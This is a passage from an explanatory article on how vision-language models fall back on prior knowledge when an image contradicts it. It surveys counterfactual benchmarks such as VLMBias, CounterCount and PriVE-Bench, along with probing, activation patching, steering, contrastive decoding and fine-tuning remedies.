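A correct answer without the image also doesn't prove that a model ignores the image when it has one. Two models might both answer "yellow" when asked the color of a banana without a picture, but when shown a green banana, one might answer "green" while the other still answers "yellow". On photographs of yellow bananas, both are right with and without the picture, so removing it doesn't reveal the difference. To detect it, a tester has to change the image in a way that changes the correct answer.

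Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested models on 2,548 yes/no questions about chest X-rays. For questions about whether a patient had a particular finding, such as fluid around the lungs, they replaced the X-ray with one from another patient with the same correct answer and, separately, with one from a patient with the opposite answer. A perfect reader would change 0% of its answers after the first swap and 100% after the second. Answering by coin toss would change about half after either swap, so the difference between the two rates is what matters.

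The first three columns of numbers below cover only questions that the system had answered correctly with the original X-ray. Balanced accuracy, like Kafle and Kanan's normalised accuracy, gives the answers "yes" and "no" equal weight, so a system that always gives the same answer scores 50%. It covers the questions that require the X-ray. All numbers are percentages, except that the difference is in points:

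| System | Changed, same correct answer | Changed, opposite correct answer | Difference | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 22.3 | 53.6 | 30.9 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7 | 48.4 | 22.7 | 61.0 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 23.9 | 53.5 | 29.6 | 57.4 |
| Mistral Small 4 119B | 13.6 | 15.0 | 1.4 | 48.9 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |
| Image classifier without a language model | 17.7 | 59.5 | 41.8 | 66.0 |

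(The difference for Gemma 4 is slightly smaller than the two rates suggest because it uses only cases with a valid answer after both swaps.)

LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question, whatever the X-ray showed. Mistral Small 4 changed some answers, but about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it changed. Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma clearly used the X-rays, yet they kept about half of their correct answers when those answers had become wrong. The language prior isn't necessarily the cause, because the image classifier, which reads no question, also kept about 40% of its answers. The classifier may have learned how common each finding is, but poor image recognition alone can also make a system miss the difference between two X-rays.

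Ordinary accuracy scores hid most of this. A text-only version of MedGemma scored 55.3% overall, higher than both LLaVA-Med-7B and Mistral Small 4. It scored 91.8% on a part of the test where every finding asked about was present, because it answered "yes" to nearly every question about a finding. Two radiologists scored 82% and 86% on a balanced set of 200 cases, while the systems scored 50–73%.

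The same study shows why accuracy without an image is hard to interpret. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the X-rays with a photograph of a cat, the three VLMs that used the images answered "no" to every question they answered, and so kept only the correct answers that were already "no", or 25–41% of their correct answers. Without any image, Qwen3-VL kept 64% of its correct answers, while Gemma 4 declined every question about a finding. These numbers depend on how a model responds to a missing or absurd image and on how many correct answers are "no", so they don't measure how much the model relies on a real X-ray.

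Covering part of the image tests whether a model uses the right region. When Lotfinia and colleagues hid the area that radiologists had marked as showing the finding, the three VLMs changed 18–34% of their correct answers. Hiding a corner area of the same size changed only 3–10%. Even the two radiologists changed only 13% and 38% of their own answers when the marked area was hidden. The rest of an X-ray often contains enough evidence, and the marked areas weren't always accurate.

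*Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models, from LLaVA 1.5 to Qwen3-VL-32B, on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a particular object is in an ordinary photograph. Accuracy was 94–98% with the full image, 76–81% with three quarters of it blacked out, and 50–57% with no image, where guessing gives 50%. The models needed the image, but a quarter of it was often sufficient. Relying on so little isn't necessarily a failure, since a visible corner of a kitchen is good evidence that there is a sink.

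The models also rarely chose "unknown" when Lan and colleagues removed the image and added it as an answer option. Six of the seven never chose it, and InternVL3-8B chose it 11% of the time. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-32B were among the six, yet they chose "unknown" about 80% of the time when the image was present but mostly noise.

In another test, Lan and colleagues used only pictures that contained the object asked about. Blacking out the object's exact shape reduced the share of "yes" answers from 93–99% to 67–94%, and blacking out a rectangle around the object reduced it to 44–84%. Both results are hard to judge because the first method leaves the object's outline visible, and with the second, a person who sees a black rectangle on a baseball player's hand might also guess that there is a glove behind it.

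Replacing the object is a fairer test because nothing is hidden. Lan and colleagues used Gemini 3 to replace the object in each picture with something unrelated, which made "no" the correct answer. Six models still answered "yes" in 27–63% of cases. Qwen3-VL-4B had the lowest rate and LLaVA 1.5 the highest, while the larger Qwen3-VL models answered "yes" in 34–35% of cases. Some of these errors could come from imperfect edits, for example if a second glove remained elsewhere in the picture. But all six models received the same edited pictures, so the edits alone can't explain why LLaVA 1.5 was wrong more than twice as often as Qwen3-VL-4B.

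## What do current models answer when the image contradicts common knowledge?

Current models often give the answer that is usually right. Leading models of early 2025 nearly always answered "four" when asked how many legs a five-legged dog had. In a 2026 test of 16 models, 39% of the answers about altered pictures gave the usual number.

These results come from counterfactual images, which are altered so that the correct answer differs from the usual answer, which is the one prior knowledge suggests. Each response is either the correct answer, the usual answer or another wrong answer, and the bias rate is the share of responses that give the usual answer.

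### Extra legs, stripes and stars

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) introduced VLMBias, a benchmark with seven domains, in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*. To make the animal pictures, they had one model list 100 well-known animals and another draw each animal from the side and then add a leg. They kept only pictures that clearly showed the extra leg, which left 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They also used image generators to alter the logos, and used code to make the pictures for the other five domains. The benchmark has 464 pictures, each in three sizes.

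The questions are neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal." They don't name the animal or hint at a number. Vo and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all of which now have successors. These are the averages over the five models:

| Domain | What is unusual | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.12 |
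| Logos on cars and shoes | A changed element, such as a fourth Adidas stripe | 6.13 |
| Flags | One star or stripe too many or too few | 9.25 |
| Chess and Chinese chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26.25 |
| Game boards | One row or column too many or too few | 2.26 |
| Optical illusions | The textbook answer is wrong in half of the pictures | 50.87 |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.44 |
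| Mean of the seven domains | | 17.05 |

All five models answered every question correctly on a set of 66 unaltered pictures. On the altered pictures, the best model, o4-mini, averaged 20.25% accuracy, and 75.70% of the five models' responses matched the usual answer. People with limited viewing time scored between about 45% and 96%, and they counted animal legs almost perfectly after two seconds.

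The models also gave much the same answers every time. When Vo and colleagues ran o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 five times, the most frequent answer to a question came up in about 93% of the runs. Most of these repeated answers were wrong.

The optical illusions need separate treatment because they are yes/no questions, so guessing gives 50%. In one, two circles of equal size look different because of the circles around them, and the altered version makes their sizes different. The models were right on 78.02% of the original illusions and 23.74% of the altered ones. The domain's average of 50.87% includes both kinds, so a model that always gave the textbook answer would also score about 50%. If only the altered illusions counted, the mean over all seven domains would fall from 17% to about 13%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was an exception, with 65.91% on the altered illusions and 42.68% on the originals.

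The patterned grids don't involve common knowledge, since Vo and colleagues invented them. The number of dots or tally marks in each cell follows a pattern, except in one cell. When the models miscounted that cell, 56% of their wrong answers fitted the pattern of the surrounding cells. So the rest of an image can also lead a model to overlook an exception.

### Can the models count at all?

Vo and colleagues attribute the models' errors on altered pictures to prior knowledge because the models scored 100% on unaltered ones. That score shows that the models recognise the subjects and have learned their usual numbers, but not that they can count, because a program that recognised a dog and looked up how many legs dogs have would also score 100%.

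A high bias rate doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose that one in 1,000 pictures of dogs shows five legs, and that a model's vision distinguishes four legs from five correctly 95% of the time. When its vision indicates five legs, the odds that there really are five are

(1 × 0.95) / (999 × 0.05) ≈ 1/53

so "four" is still by far the better answer. This model would have a bias rate of 100% on five-legged dogs even though it combines the prior and the evidence correctly. Its problem is that its vision isn't reliable enough to overcome such a strong prior. The bias rate does rule out random miscounting, which would produce "six" and "three" as well as "four". But it can't distinguish a model that sees the fifth leg and disregards it from one that sees it too poorly.

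Some results suggest that poor vision contributes to the errors. Accuracy was 17.57% for logos on shoes but 0.44% for logos on cars, where the logo takes up much less of the picture. It was also higher for stars on flags (11.79%) than for stripes (4.52%), which touch each other and are harder to separate.

One control is to remove whatever reveals the subject while keeping the parts to be counted. Vo and colleagues cut the target out of the photographs and removed or changed the surroundings in the drawn images. If a model then counts correctly, it had the ability all along. Averaged over the five models, the results in per cent were:

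| | Correct | Usual answer | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 17.05 | 75.70 | about 7 |
| Background removed | 38.14 | 35.12 | about 27 |

Accuracy more than doubled, so the surroundings had caused many of the errors. The share of usual answers fell by 41 points, but accuracy rose by only 21, so roughly half of the answers that no longer followed the prior were still wrong. This suggests that the models also had trouble counting. Part of the gain may come from better visibility, since the legs are easier to find when there is little else in the picture.

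Adding a clue about what the subject is avoids this last problem, because the counted parts stay just as visible. When Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above the picture, accuracy fell from 17.05% to 12.56%. The prior must have caused at least this drop, unless the text distracted the models in some other way.

The most direct control uses objects that have no usual number. Vo and colleagues asked LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model, to distinguish four plain rectangles from five, and animals with four legs from animals with five. It was right 65.52% of the time for rectangles and 49.71% for animals, where guessing gives 50%. It answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. The difference is what one would expect if the prior did harm, although rectangles are also easier to see than legs. But 65.52% is a poor result for counting to five, so this model's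 errors on animals can't all be due to the prior. (A classifier that used the model's internal image features did much better, which raises the question of where the information is lost.)

Results from one small model are weak evidence about the leading models. This control matters most for the game boards, because the models scored 0% on the altered Go boards. A standard Go board has 19 lines in each direction, so testing the models on a plain grid with 18 or 20 lines would show whether they can count that many.

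VLMBias also includes yes/no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The five models were right on all the unaltered pictures but only 25.11% of the altered ones, which is too far below 50% to be explained by guessing. The models could be relying on common knowledge, or they could tend to say "yes", since the correct answer was "yes" for every unaltered picture and "no" for every altered one. Asking whether the animal has five legs would separate these two explanations.

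Vo and colleagues later tested two newer models. GPT-5's accuracy was 30.72%, well above that of the five earlier models, but only 4.76% on the animals. Grok 4 scored 17.71%, about the same as the earlier average, with a bias rate of 54.32%. It followed the prior much less often than the earlier models but made other mistakes instead, so a lower bias rate doesn't necessarily mean better answers.

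### Questions that mention the usual answer

In *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025) introduced ViLP, a benchmark of 300 questions with three pictures each. The usual answer (the prior answer) is correct for one picture, and the other two have different correct answers (the test answers). For example, a question about the shape of a soccer ball comes with pictures of a sphere, a cube and a torus (a ring shape). In one version of the benchmark, the question follows the statement that soccer balls are typically spheres.

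Without any picture, GPT-4o gave the prior answer to 92.33% of the questions that included such a sentence and almost never gave a test answer. The test pictures therefore can't be answered from the text. These are the scores on them, in per cent:

| | Usual answer stated | Sentence left out |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.33 | 98.67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.00 | 59.33 |
| GPT-4o | 66.17 | 56.00 |
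| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 54.50 | 69.17 |
| LLaVA 1.5 (13 billion parameters) | 35.33 | 41.50 |

All these models are from 2024 or earlier. A sentence stating the usual answer was meant to mislead them. It misled LLaVA 1.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash but helped GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Luo and colleagues suggest that the sentence clarifies what the question is about. A remark about spheres, for instance, indicates that the answer should be a geometric shape.

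A score on such questions is therefore hard to interpret. A model that answers "sphere" may have ignored the picture or given more weight to the text. The hint may also have contributed to a correct answer. The neutral questions in VLMBias avoid both problems. ViLP is less neutral even without the sentence, because many of its questions still imply the usual answer, such as one about a pink animal standing on one leg in the water. Without a picture, GPT-4o gave the usual answer to 71.33% of these shorter questions.

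Some of ViLP's questions are also debatable. One asks which city Red Square is in, judging from the image, and the test answers are London and Paris. GPT-4o answered "Moscow" each time, which is true of Red Square but counts as an error. Only single-word answers are accepted. LLaVA-OneVision-72B scored 1.67% because it usually wrote longer answers, and it would have scored 45% if its correct longer answers had counted.

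Vo and colleagues report that two other benchmarks also put the usual answer or a misleading claim into the question. VLind-Bench asks yes/no questions about 2,576 counterfactual images, and the best score they list is 89.4%, by GPT-4o. HallusionBench asks yes/no questions about 181 hand-altered images, and the best score they list is 31.4%, by GPT-4V.

### Counting small numbers in 2026

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, criticise VLMBias for including large numbers, which are hard to count even without a misleading prior. Most of their questions involve small numbers. They used an image generator to make ordinary pictures and then edit them, for example by changing a cat with one tail to show three. They checked every picture by hand and replaced those with errors. The dataset has 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures in 17 categories.

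The test covered 14 open models and two commercial ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, both from the summer of 2026. The models chose from four numbers, which always included the correct one and the usual one. Reasoning was off by default, so the results don't show how the models perform when they reason step by step.

Average accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones, slightly below the average. The open models Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B did best on the altered pictures, with 64.6% and 62.1%. GPT-5.6 Luna also scored below both.

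Of all the answers about altered pictures, 39.1% gave the usual number and 11.4% gave one of the two other wrong numbers. The usual number thus accounted for 77% of the errors, compared with the third expected if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options. The pattern persisted when the models had to produce the number themselves instead of choosing from four options. In that test, 46.8% of the answers about altered pictures were correct and 39.3% gave the usual number.

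A majority vote among 25 people was right on 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. A majority vote is usually more accurate than one person. If each person were right 70% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. The participants also knew that pictures might be altered, for example to show a cat with three legs, because they had passed a qualifying test in which six of the ten pictures were altered. But they had to get at least 87.5% right in that test, so individuals were probably far better than the models too.

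The results also confirm that accuracy on ordinary pictures is a poor measure of counting ability. On altered pictures, accuracy fell from 69% when the correct number was two to 20% when it was seven or more, but on ordinary pictures it showed no such decline. A model can use common knowledge to answer that a spider has eight legs without counting them, so a larger number doesn't make the question harder.

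Missing parts misled the models more than added ones. The bias rate was 64–67% when the edit removed something, such as one of four legs, and 22–36% when it added something, such as two more tails. An extra tail is visible, but a missing leg has to be inferred. In many real photographs where an animal seems to have three legs, the fourth is just hidden from view, so "four" is often a sensible answer unless the picture makes clear that the leg is gone.

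Alzahrani and colleagues also replaced the subject's name in the question with a general word, so that "parrot" became "animal". Accuracy and bias hardly changed. The models apparently identified the parrot from the image and then gave the usual number for parrots. Withholding the image, as in the previous section, wouldn't reveal this kind of error, because "How many legs does this animal have?" has no single usual answer when the animal is unknown.

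### Errors beyond counting

Counterfactual tests can also change colours, patterns and missing parts. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, introduced PriVE-Bench in July 2026. It covers five domains, and in its main test the prompts mention the usual answer before asking the question, as in the first version of ViLP. These are the averages over eight models, in per cent:

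| Domain | What is altered | Correct, ordinary image | Correct, altered image | Usual answer, altered image | Other errors, altered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | An expected part is missing | 84.2 | 52.8 | 43.3 | 3.9 |
| Counting | The number of parts or objects | 83.1 | 17.0 | 77.9 | 5.1 |
| Fashion | Logos and monograms | 66.1 | 29.5 | 68.4 | 2.1 |
| Common objects | Colour and other familiar features | 85.7 | 53.9 | 45.5 | 0.6 |
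| Brain scans | The tumour area comes from another type of scan | 53.4 | 34.6 | 59.2 | 6.2 |

The models tested were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and six open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which both now have successors, each averaged about 47% accuracy on the altered images and gave the usual answer about 51% of the time. Accuracy varied widely by domain. GPT-5 was right on 85.1% of the altered common objects but only 15.1% of the altered counts.

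Counting questions again produced the most errors that matched the prior. The 66-point drop from ordinary to altered images is larger than the drop in CounterCount, but the two figures aren't comparable because CounterCount doesn't mention the usual answer and the two studies tested different models and images.

The models' scores on ordinary images were far from perfect. In the altered brain scans, the researchers replaced the tumour's pixels with those from a scan of the same patient made with a different MRI setting. The models had to judge whether the tumour area matched the rest. They averaged 53.4% when it did and 34.6% when it didn't, or 44% overall, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing on a yes/no question. They most likely couldn't do the task, so their errors are weak evidence of a prior.

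Gemma 3 12B scored much higher on the altered scans (66.8%) than on the ordinary ones (31.1%), which would happen if it reported a mismatch in most scans. GPT-5 also scored higher on altered common objects than on ordinary ones (85.1% against 72.6%). One possible reason is that stating what is usual in the prompt makes some models more likely to report an exception.

### Where models now do well

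In CounterCount, the models correctly answered 82% of questions about altered buildings and 78% of those about altered flags and food. They did worst on insects and other bugs (20%) and mythical creatures (29%). The bias rate was 9% for buildings but 73% for bugs.

The strength of the prior may explain part of this difference. Real cottages vary in how many chimneys they have, so a cottage with three is only slightly unusual, whereas spiders nearly always have eight legs. Chimneys are also thicker than a spider's legs and easier to tell apart. Both differences would make chimneys easier to count, so we can't tell from the category scores which matters more.

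Difficulty depends on more than the subject of the image. The models in VLMBias got 9% of the flag questions right, compared with 78% in CounterCount. CounterCount tested newer models, which may be better, and let them choose from four options, which makes the task easier. The edits also differ. CounterCount includes a Japanese flag with two red circles instead of one, which is much easier to notice than an extra stripe on a flag that already has a dozen.

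Models can often answer from the image even when it contradicts common knowledge. GPT-5 scored 85% on common objects, and GPT-4o scored 89% on VLind-Bench. They still do worst when they have to count small or similar parts of something familiar.

### How common are such pictures?

We can't answer this from these benchmarks, because they consist of pictures made or chosen to contradict what people expect. Luo and colleagues write that images like theirs don't exist naturally. That is true of a ring-shaped soccer ball, but dogs do lose legs, sellers put slightly wrong logos on counterfeit shoes, and image generators draw hands with six fingers. The high bias rate for missing parts may therefore matter more in practice than the errors on five-headed giraffes.

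Everyday exceptions also tend to contradict weaker priors than extreme ones do. Green bananas, for example, are far more common than five-legged dogs. A model that miscounts the dog's legs could still name the banana's color correctly, so scores on extreme pictures probably overstate how often models misjudge ordinary exceptions.

If one in 1,000 questions involved a picture like those in CounterCount, the average accuracy of the 16 models would fall by only about 0.04 points (0.001 × 42.1), which is too small for an ordinary benchmark to detect. But people often ask about a picture because they suspect that something is unusual, for example when a buyer wants to know whether a logo is genuine. If half the questions were about altered pictures, average accuracy would be about 71%, compared with 91.6% on ordinary pictures alone.

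## Where does a model lose the visual evidence, and what restores it?

Evidence of large, clearly visible features, such as an animal's legs, usually survives the image encoder, and much of it remains in the language model's last layer. Researchers have shown this only for small open models, because they can't look inside the big commercial ones. Finer details often disappear earlier.

A VLM may answer "four" when asked how many legs a five-legged dog has for one of two reasons. Its encoder may not have captured the fifth leg, so the language model can rely only on its prior that dogs have four legs. Or the language model may have received the information but not used it. A better encoder or a larger image would help in the first case but not in the second.

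### Details that the encoder misses

If an encoder turns two different pictures into nearly the same vectors, the language model can't tell them apart. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) built its benchmark, MMVP, from pairs of pictures that people could easily distinguish but that CLIP, the encoder in many VLMs of the time, represented almost identically. VLMs did badly on questions about these differences, and they tended to fail on the same kinds of difference that CLIP missed. Adding features from another image network, trained without captions, improved the answers. This improvement is stronger evidence than the shared failures that the encoder loses visual information, because it came from changing the visual features.

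Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, treat it as largely settled that encoders discard fine textures and small objects. Later systems often combine several encoders for this reason. Li and colleagues therefore ask about coarser properties, such as colour and the number of legs, which a good encoder should capture.

### Reading the evidence with a probe

Linear probing tests whether a model's internal vectors contain a particular piece of information. The model stays frozen, and researchers train a simple classifier on one of its vectors, h:

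P(five legs) = σ(w · h + b)

Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b. If the probe is accurate on new pictures, a weighted sum of the numbers in h is enough to extract the answer.

Vo and colleagues probed LLaVA-OneVision-S, whose language model has only half a billion parameters. They generated 6,594 pictures of mammals with four or five legs and tested the probe on 696 of them. They did the same with pictures of four or five plain rectangles. These are the accuracies in per cent, where guessing gives 50%:

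| Source of the answer | Animals | Animals, cropped to the legs | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder's output | 95.26 | 95.98 | 99.42 |
| Probe after the connecting module | 91.24 | 93.39 | 98.41 |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.08 | 95.40 | 100.00 |
| The model itself | 49.71 | 41.95 | 65.52 |

Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides it with memorised knowledge. The probe supports the claim about the encoder, at least for this model. But memorised knowledge can't explain the model's errors on rectangles. The last-layer probe was right about every one of those pictures, so something else must have kept the model from using the information.

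The results on cropped animals support the same conclusion. After cropping, the model answered "four" for 78.30% of five-legged animals, down from 99.43%, but the model's overall accuracy fell. If half of the test pictures showed four legs, the model must have miscounted the legs in at least 16% of those pictures.

The probe may also have relied on a shortcut. If only the five-legged pictures were edited, as in VLMBias, the probe could have learned to detect traces of editing rather than the fifth leg.

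### Why decodable information may not be usable

A probe learns the best way to read one piece of information, whereas the model has to use whatever connections its own training produced. Suppose that a vector contains just two numbers. The first, h₁, is 1 if the picture shows a dog. The second, h₂, is 1 if there is a fifth leg and −1 if there isn't. The model computes

score("four") = 3h₁

score("five") = h₁ + 0.5h₂

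For a dog, a fifth leg raises the score of "five" from 0.5 to 1.5, but "four" scores 3 either way, so the model always answers "four". A probe that reads h₂ is right every time. It would be just as accurate if the model gave h₂ a weight of 0 instead of 0.5, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the model weighs the evidence too lightly or doesn't use it at all.

Real models sometimes give visual evidence too little weight. Lan and colleagues measured the probability of "yes" for questions about objects that were in the photograph. It averaged 93% with the original photograph and 60% after they replaced the object with something unrelated. The drop was often too small to change the answer.

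### Redrawing the image from the last layer

Li and colleagues instead checked for the evidence by reconstructing the picture. They passed the vectors at the image positions in the language model's last layer through a small network to an image generator. They trained this network and the generator only on ordinary photographs and left the VLM unchanged, so a fifth leg in the reconstructed picture almost certainly came from the VLM's vectors.

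The experiment used the animals from VLMBias and three small models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma 4 E2B, which had almost never counted the animals' legs correctly. Two people counted the legs in the redrawn pictures and found the altered number in 93.4% of the pictures for Qwen2.5-VL and 97.8% for each of the other two. Fine textures came out less well. Traces of editing can't explain this result, since people counted actual legs.

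However, the model doesn't use these last-layer image vectors to answer. It computes the answer from the vector at the last position of the prompt, and no step after the last layer can move information there from the image positions. The experiment shows that the evidence survives, but not that it reaches the position where the model forms its answer. A redrawn picture, like a photograph, also shows the legs without stating their number, so they still have to be counted. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to how the model uses the evidence rather than to its perception. That is reasonable if "using" includes counting, which these models may do badly.

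### Where the image and the prior compete

To find out what determines an answer, researchers have to change something inside the model. Activation patching does this in three steps:

1. Run the model on one prompt and save its internal vectors.
2. Run it on a second prompt that should lead to a different answer.
3. Replace one vector in the second run with the saved one, and measure how far the answer moves towards that of the first run.

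If the answer moves, the vector carries something that influences it, which a probe can't establish.

Li and colleagues built WhatIfVis to get pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the model should rely on the image. The benchmark has 3,049 counterfactual examples about place and time, colour, number, size and weight. Each question appears twice, once with an instruction to consider only the image and once with an instruction to ignore it. For a picture of a five-legged horse, the correct answer is "five" under the first instruction and "four" under the second. Paired accuracy is the share of examples for which, under both instructions, the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the other answer.

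Six small models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families had an average paired accuracy of 14.7%. Choosing at random would give 25%. They were right 45.7% of the time when told to consider only the image and 68.9% of the time when told to ignore it. Subtracting the 14.7% from each number gives the share of examples for which they gave the same answer both times. Li and colleagues also ran the test with a sentence that states the unusual fact in place of the image. The numbers are percentages:

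| Answers under the two instructions | Image | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Followed both instructions | 14.7 | 43.4 |
| Gave the usual answer both times | 54.2 | 26.1 |
| Gave the answer from the image or sentence both times | 31.0 | 30.5 |

With images, the instruction made no difference in about 85% of cases. The models stuck to the usual answer about twice as often with images as with sentences, but stuck to the new information about equally often with both. The comparison favours sentences, because a sentence states the number and an image requires the model to count.

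The original models followed both instructions too rarely for patching, so Li and colleagues fine-tuned them first. They then patched the outputs of the attention layers at the last position of the prompt. In each model, the answer shifted within one band of middle to upper layers. They call these bands narrow, although the widest spans 12 layers. Fine-tuning may have created or sharpened the bands, so the original models may not resolve the conflict in the same layers.

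In the last layer of each band, Li and colleagues looked for a single direction that represents the choice between image and prior. They describe it by a vector u of length 1. Steering replaces the part of the model's vector h that lies along u with a constant c and leaves the rest alone:

h_new = h − (u · h)u + cu

For example, if h = (3, 4), u = (1, 0) and c = −2, the result is (−2, 4). Changing c can shift the preference between the image and the prior.

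Steering also worked in the original models. Without any instruction in the prompt, it raised paired accuracy from 14.7% to 37.7%, while steering in a random direction lowered it to 5.9%. For ordinary VQA, only the setting that favours the image matters, and the gain is smaller there. The steered models gave the usual answer 77.6% of the time when they were supposed to, so they gave the image's answer at most 60.1% of the time when they were supposed to (37.7 + 100 − 77.6), compared with 45.7% before steering.

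### Attention to the parts that need counting

Alzahrani and colleagues studied attention, which determines how much information one position in the sequence takes from the others. In CounterCount, the position that produces the answer gave more attention to the altered parts when the model was right than when it was wrong, by 35.2% in Qwen3-VL-8B and 19.6% in Gemma 3 4B. This doesn't show that attention causes correct answers, since a large, obvious extra leg might both attract more attention and be easier to count.

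They therefore increased this attention directly. Adding ln α to the attention score of a visual token multiplies its weight by α before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. If the tokens with the legs receive 5% of the attention and α = 3, their new share is

3 × 0.05 / (3 × 0.05 + 0.95) ≈ 13.6%

Alzahrani and colleagues did this in the 5–10% of attention heads (units that each compute their own weights) that already focused most on the marked areas. In some settings, they also blocked attention to the rest of the image. Across 14 open models, average accuracy on altered pictures rose by 3.3 points and the bias rate fell by 4.0 points. These gains are small, even though they had marked the right area in every picture and chose the best of 12 settings for each model.

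Making the subject harder to recognise gave a similar gain. When Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, accuracy rose by 4.3 points. But the parts alone, such as a bird's legs, are often enough to identify the subject.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, got larger gains by decoding the visual tokens inside the model into words and blocking the tokens that pointed to the usual answer. In a picture of a three-legged peacock, for example, they blocked tokens that decoded to "peacock". On pictures of ordinary and altered animals, this raised Gemma 4 31B's counting accuracy from 40.9% to 58.8% and Qwen3-VL-32B's by 14.2 points. Blocking an equal number of random tokens helped both models less, so recognising the animal seems to cause some of the errors.

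### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding tries to remove the prior from the answer without any training. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced a version for VLMs in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*. The model scores every possible next token twice, once with the image and once with a distorted copy, and combines the scores:

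new score = (1 + a) × score with the image − a × score with the distorted image

This is the same as taking the ordinary score and adding a times the amount by which the clear image raised it. Suppose a = 1 and the picture shows a green banana:

| | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the image | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Score with the distorted image | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| New score | 2 × 2.0 − 2.0 = 2.0 | 2 × 1.8 − 0.5 = 3.1 |

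"Yellow" has the higher ordinary score, but it scores just as well when the banana is barely visible. The clear image raises the score for "green" by 1.3 points, so after the subtraction "green" scores 3.1 and "yellow" 2.0. CF-VQA used nearly the same subtraction for answer classifiers, but it needed a specially trained question branch.

Contrastive decoding raises the score of any answer that the clear image makes more likely, whatever the reason. Even an absurd answer gets a higher score if the image makes it slightly more likely. The method therefore usually discards every token whose ordinary probability is below some fraction of the highest one.

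In *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025), Yin, Si and Wang argue that this filter explains part of the reported improvement. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 92% and "no" 8%, and the filter removes any answer below a tenth of the highest probability, here 9.2%. If the model picks its answer at random according to these probabilities, it says "no" 8% of the time without the filter and never with it. If "yes" is correct, the filter improves accuracy, but always choosing the most probable answer would have the same effect.

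Yin and colleagues also question gains on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about objects. Contrastive decoding pushed answers in one direction, which raises the score if the model had leaned too far in the other. They built sham methods that make such adjustments without trying to correct the model's use of the image, and these produced comparable gains. As in Shrestha and colleagues' tests of HINT and SCR with the wrong image regions, a better score didn't mean that the method worked for the intended reason. Gains on POPE are therefore poor evidence that subtraction helps with a green banana, though the criticism doesn't rule that out.

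### Training on altered images

Luo and colleagues proposed a training method called Image-DPO in the paper that introduced ViLP. It adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which normally trains a language model to prefer one answer over another. In Image-DPO, the question and answer stay the same and the image changes. The model should find the answer more probable with the good image than with a spoiled copy, which may be blurred, pixelated or edited to show something else. The loss for one example is

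L = −ln σ( β [ r(good image) − r(spoiled image) ] )

where r is the logarithm of the answer's probability divided by its probability before training, and β sets the strength of the preference. If training makes "green" more probable for every image alike, the two values of r stay equal and the loss stays at −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If r rises to 0.5 for the good image and falls to −0.5 for the spoiled one, the loss with β = 1 drops to 0.31. The model can only achieve this by responding to the image.

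Luo and colleagues report improvements for LLaVA 1.5 and Cambrian, both from 2024 or earlier. But a model could also lower the loss by learning to give every answer a lower probability when an image is blurred. Edited images reduce this risk because they can be as sharp as the originals.

Supervised fine-tuning is simpler because it just trains the model on questions with their correct answers. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their six models only on the WhatIfVis questions about place and time, such as what surrounds the Eiffel Tower in a picture that puts it in a desert. Average paired accuracy over all five kinds of question rose from 14.7% to 52.7%. It approached 80% for place, time and colour, although the models hadn't trained on colour. The models remained much worse at number and weight, and teaching a model when to trust the image is of limited use if it can't reliably count what the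 image shows.

### Crops, enlarged views and pointing

If small details are the problem, enlarging the relevant area should help. Sun and colleagues tested this with PriVE-Tools, which gives models boxes, outlines, crops or enlarged views of the altered area, without labels or descriptions of the change. Only crops and enlarged views were available in all five domains of their benchmark. In a separate test, the models received the ordinary and altered images together and had to compare them.

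These are the changes in percentage points compared with the altered image alone. The first two columns of numbers show whichever of the crop and the enlarged view gave the better accuracy for that model:

| Model | Crop or enlarged view, accuracy | Crop or enlarged view, bias rate | Both images, accuracy | Both images, bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +4.5 | −4.3 | +7.8 | −8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +11.8 | −10.6 | +0.7 | −1.7 |
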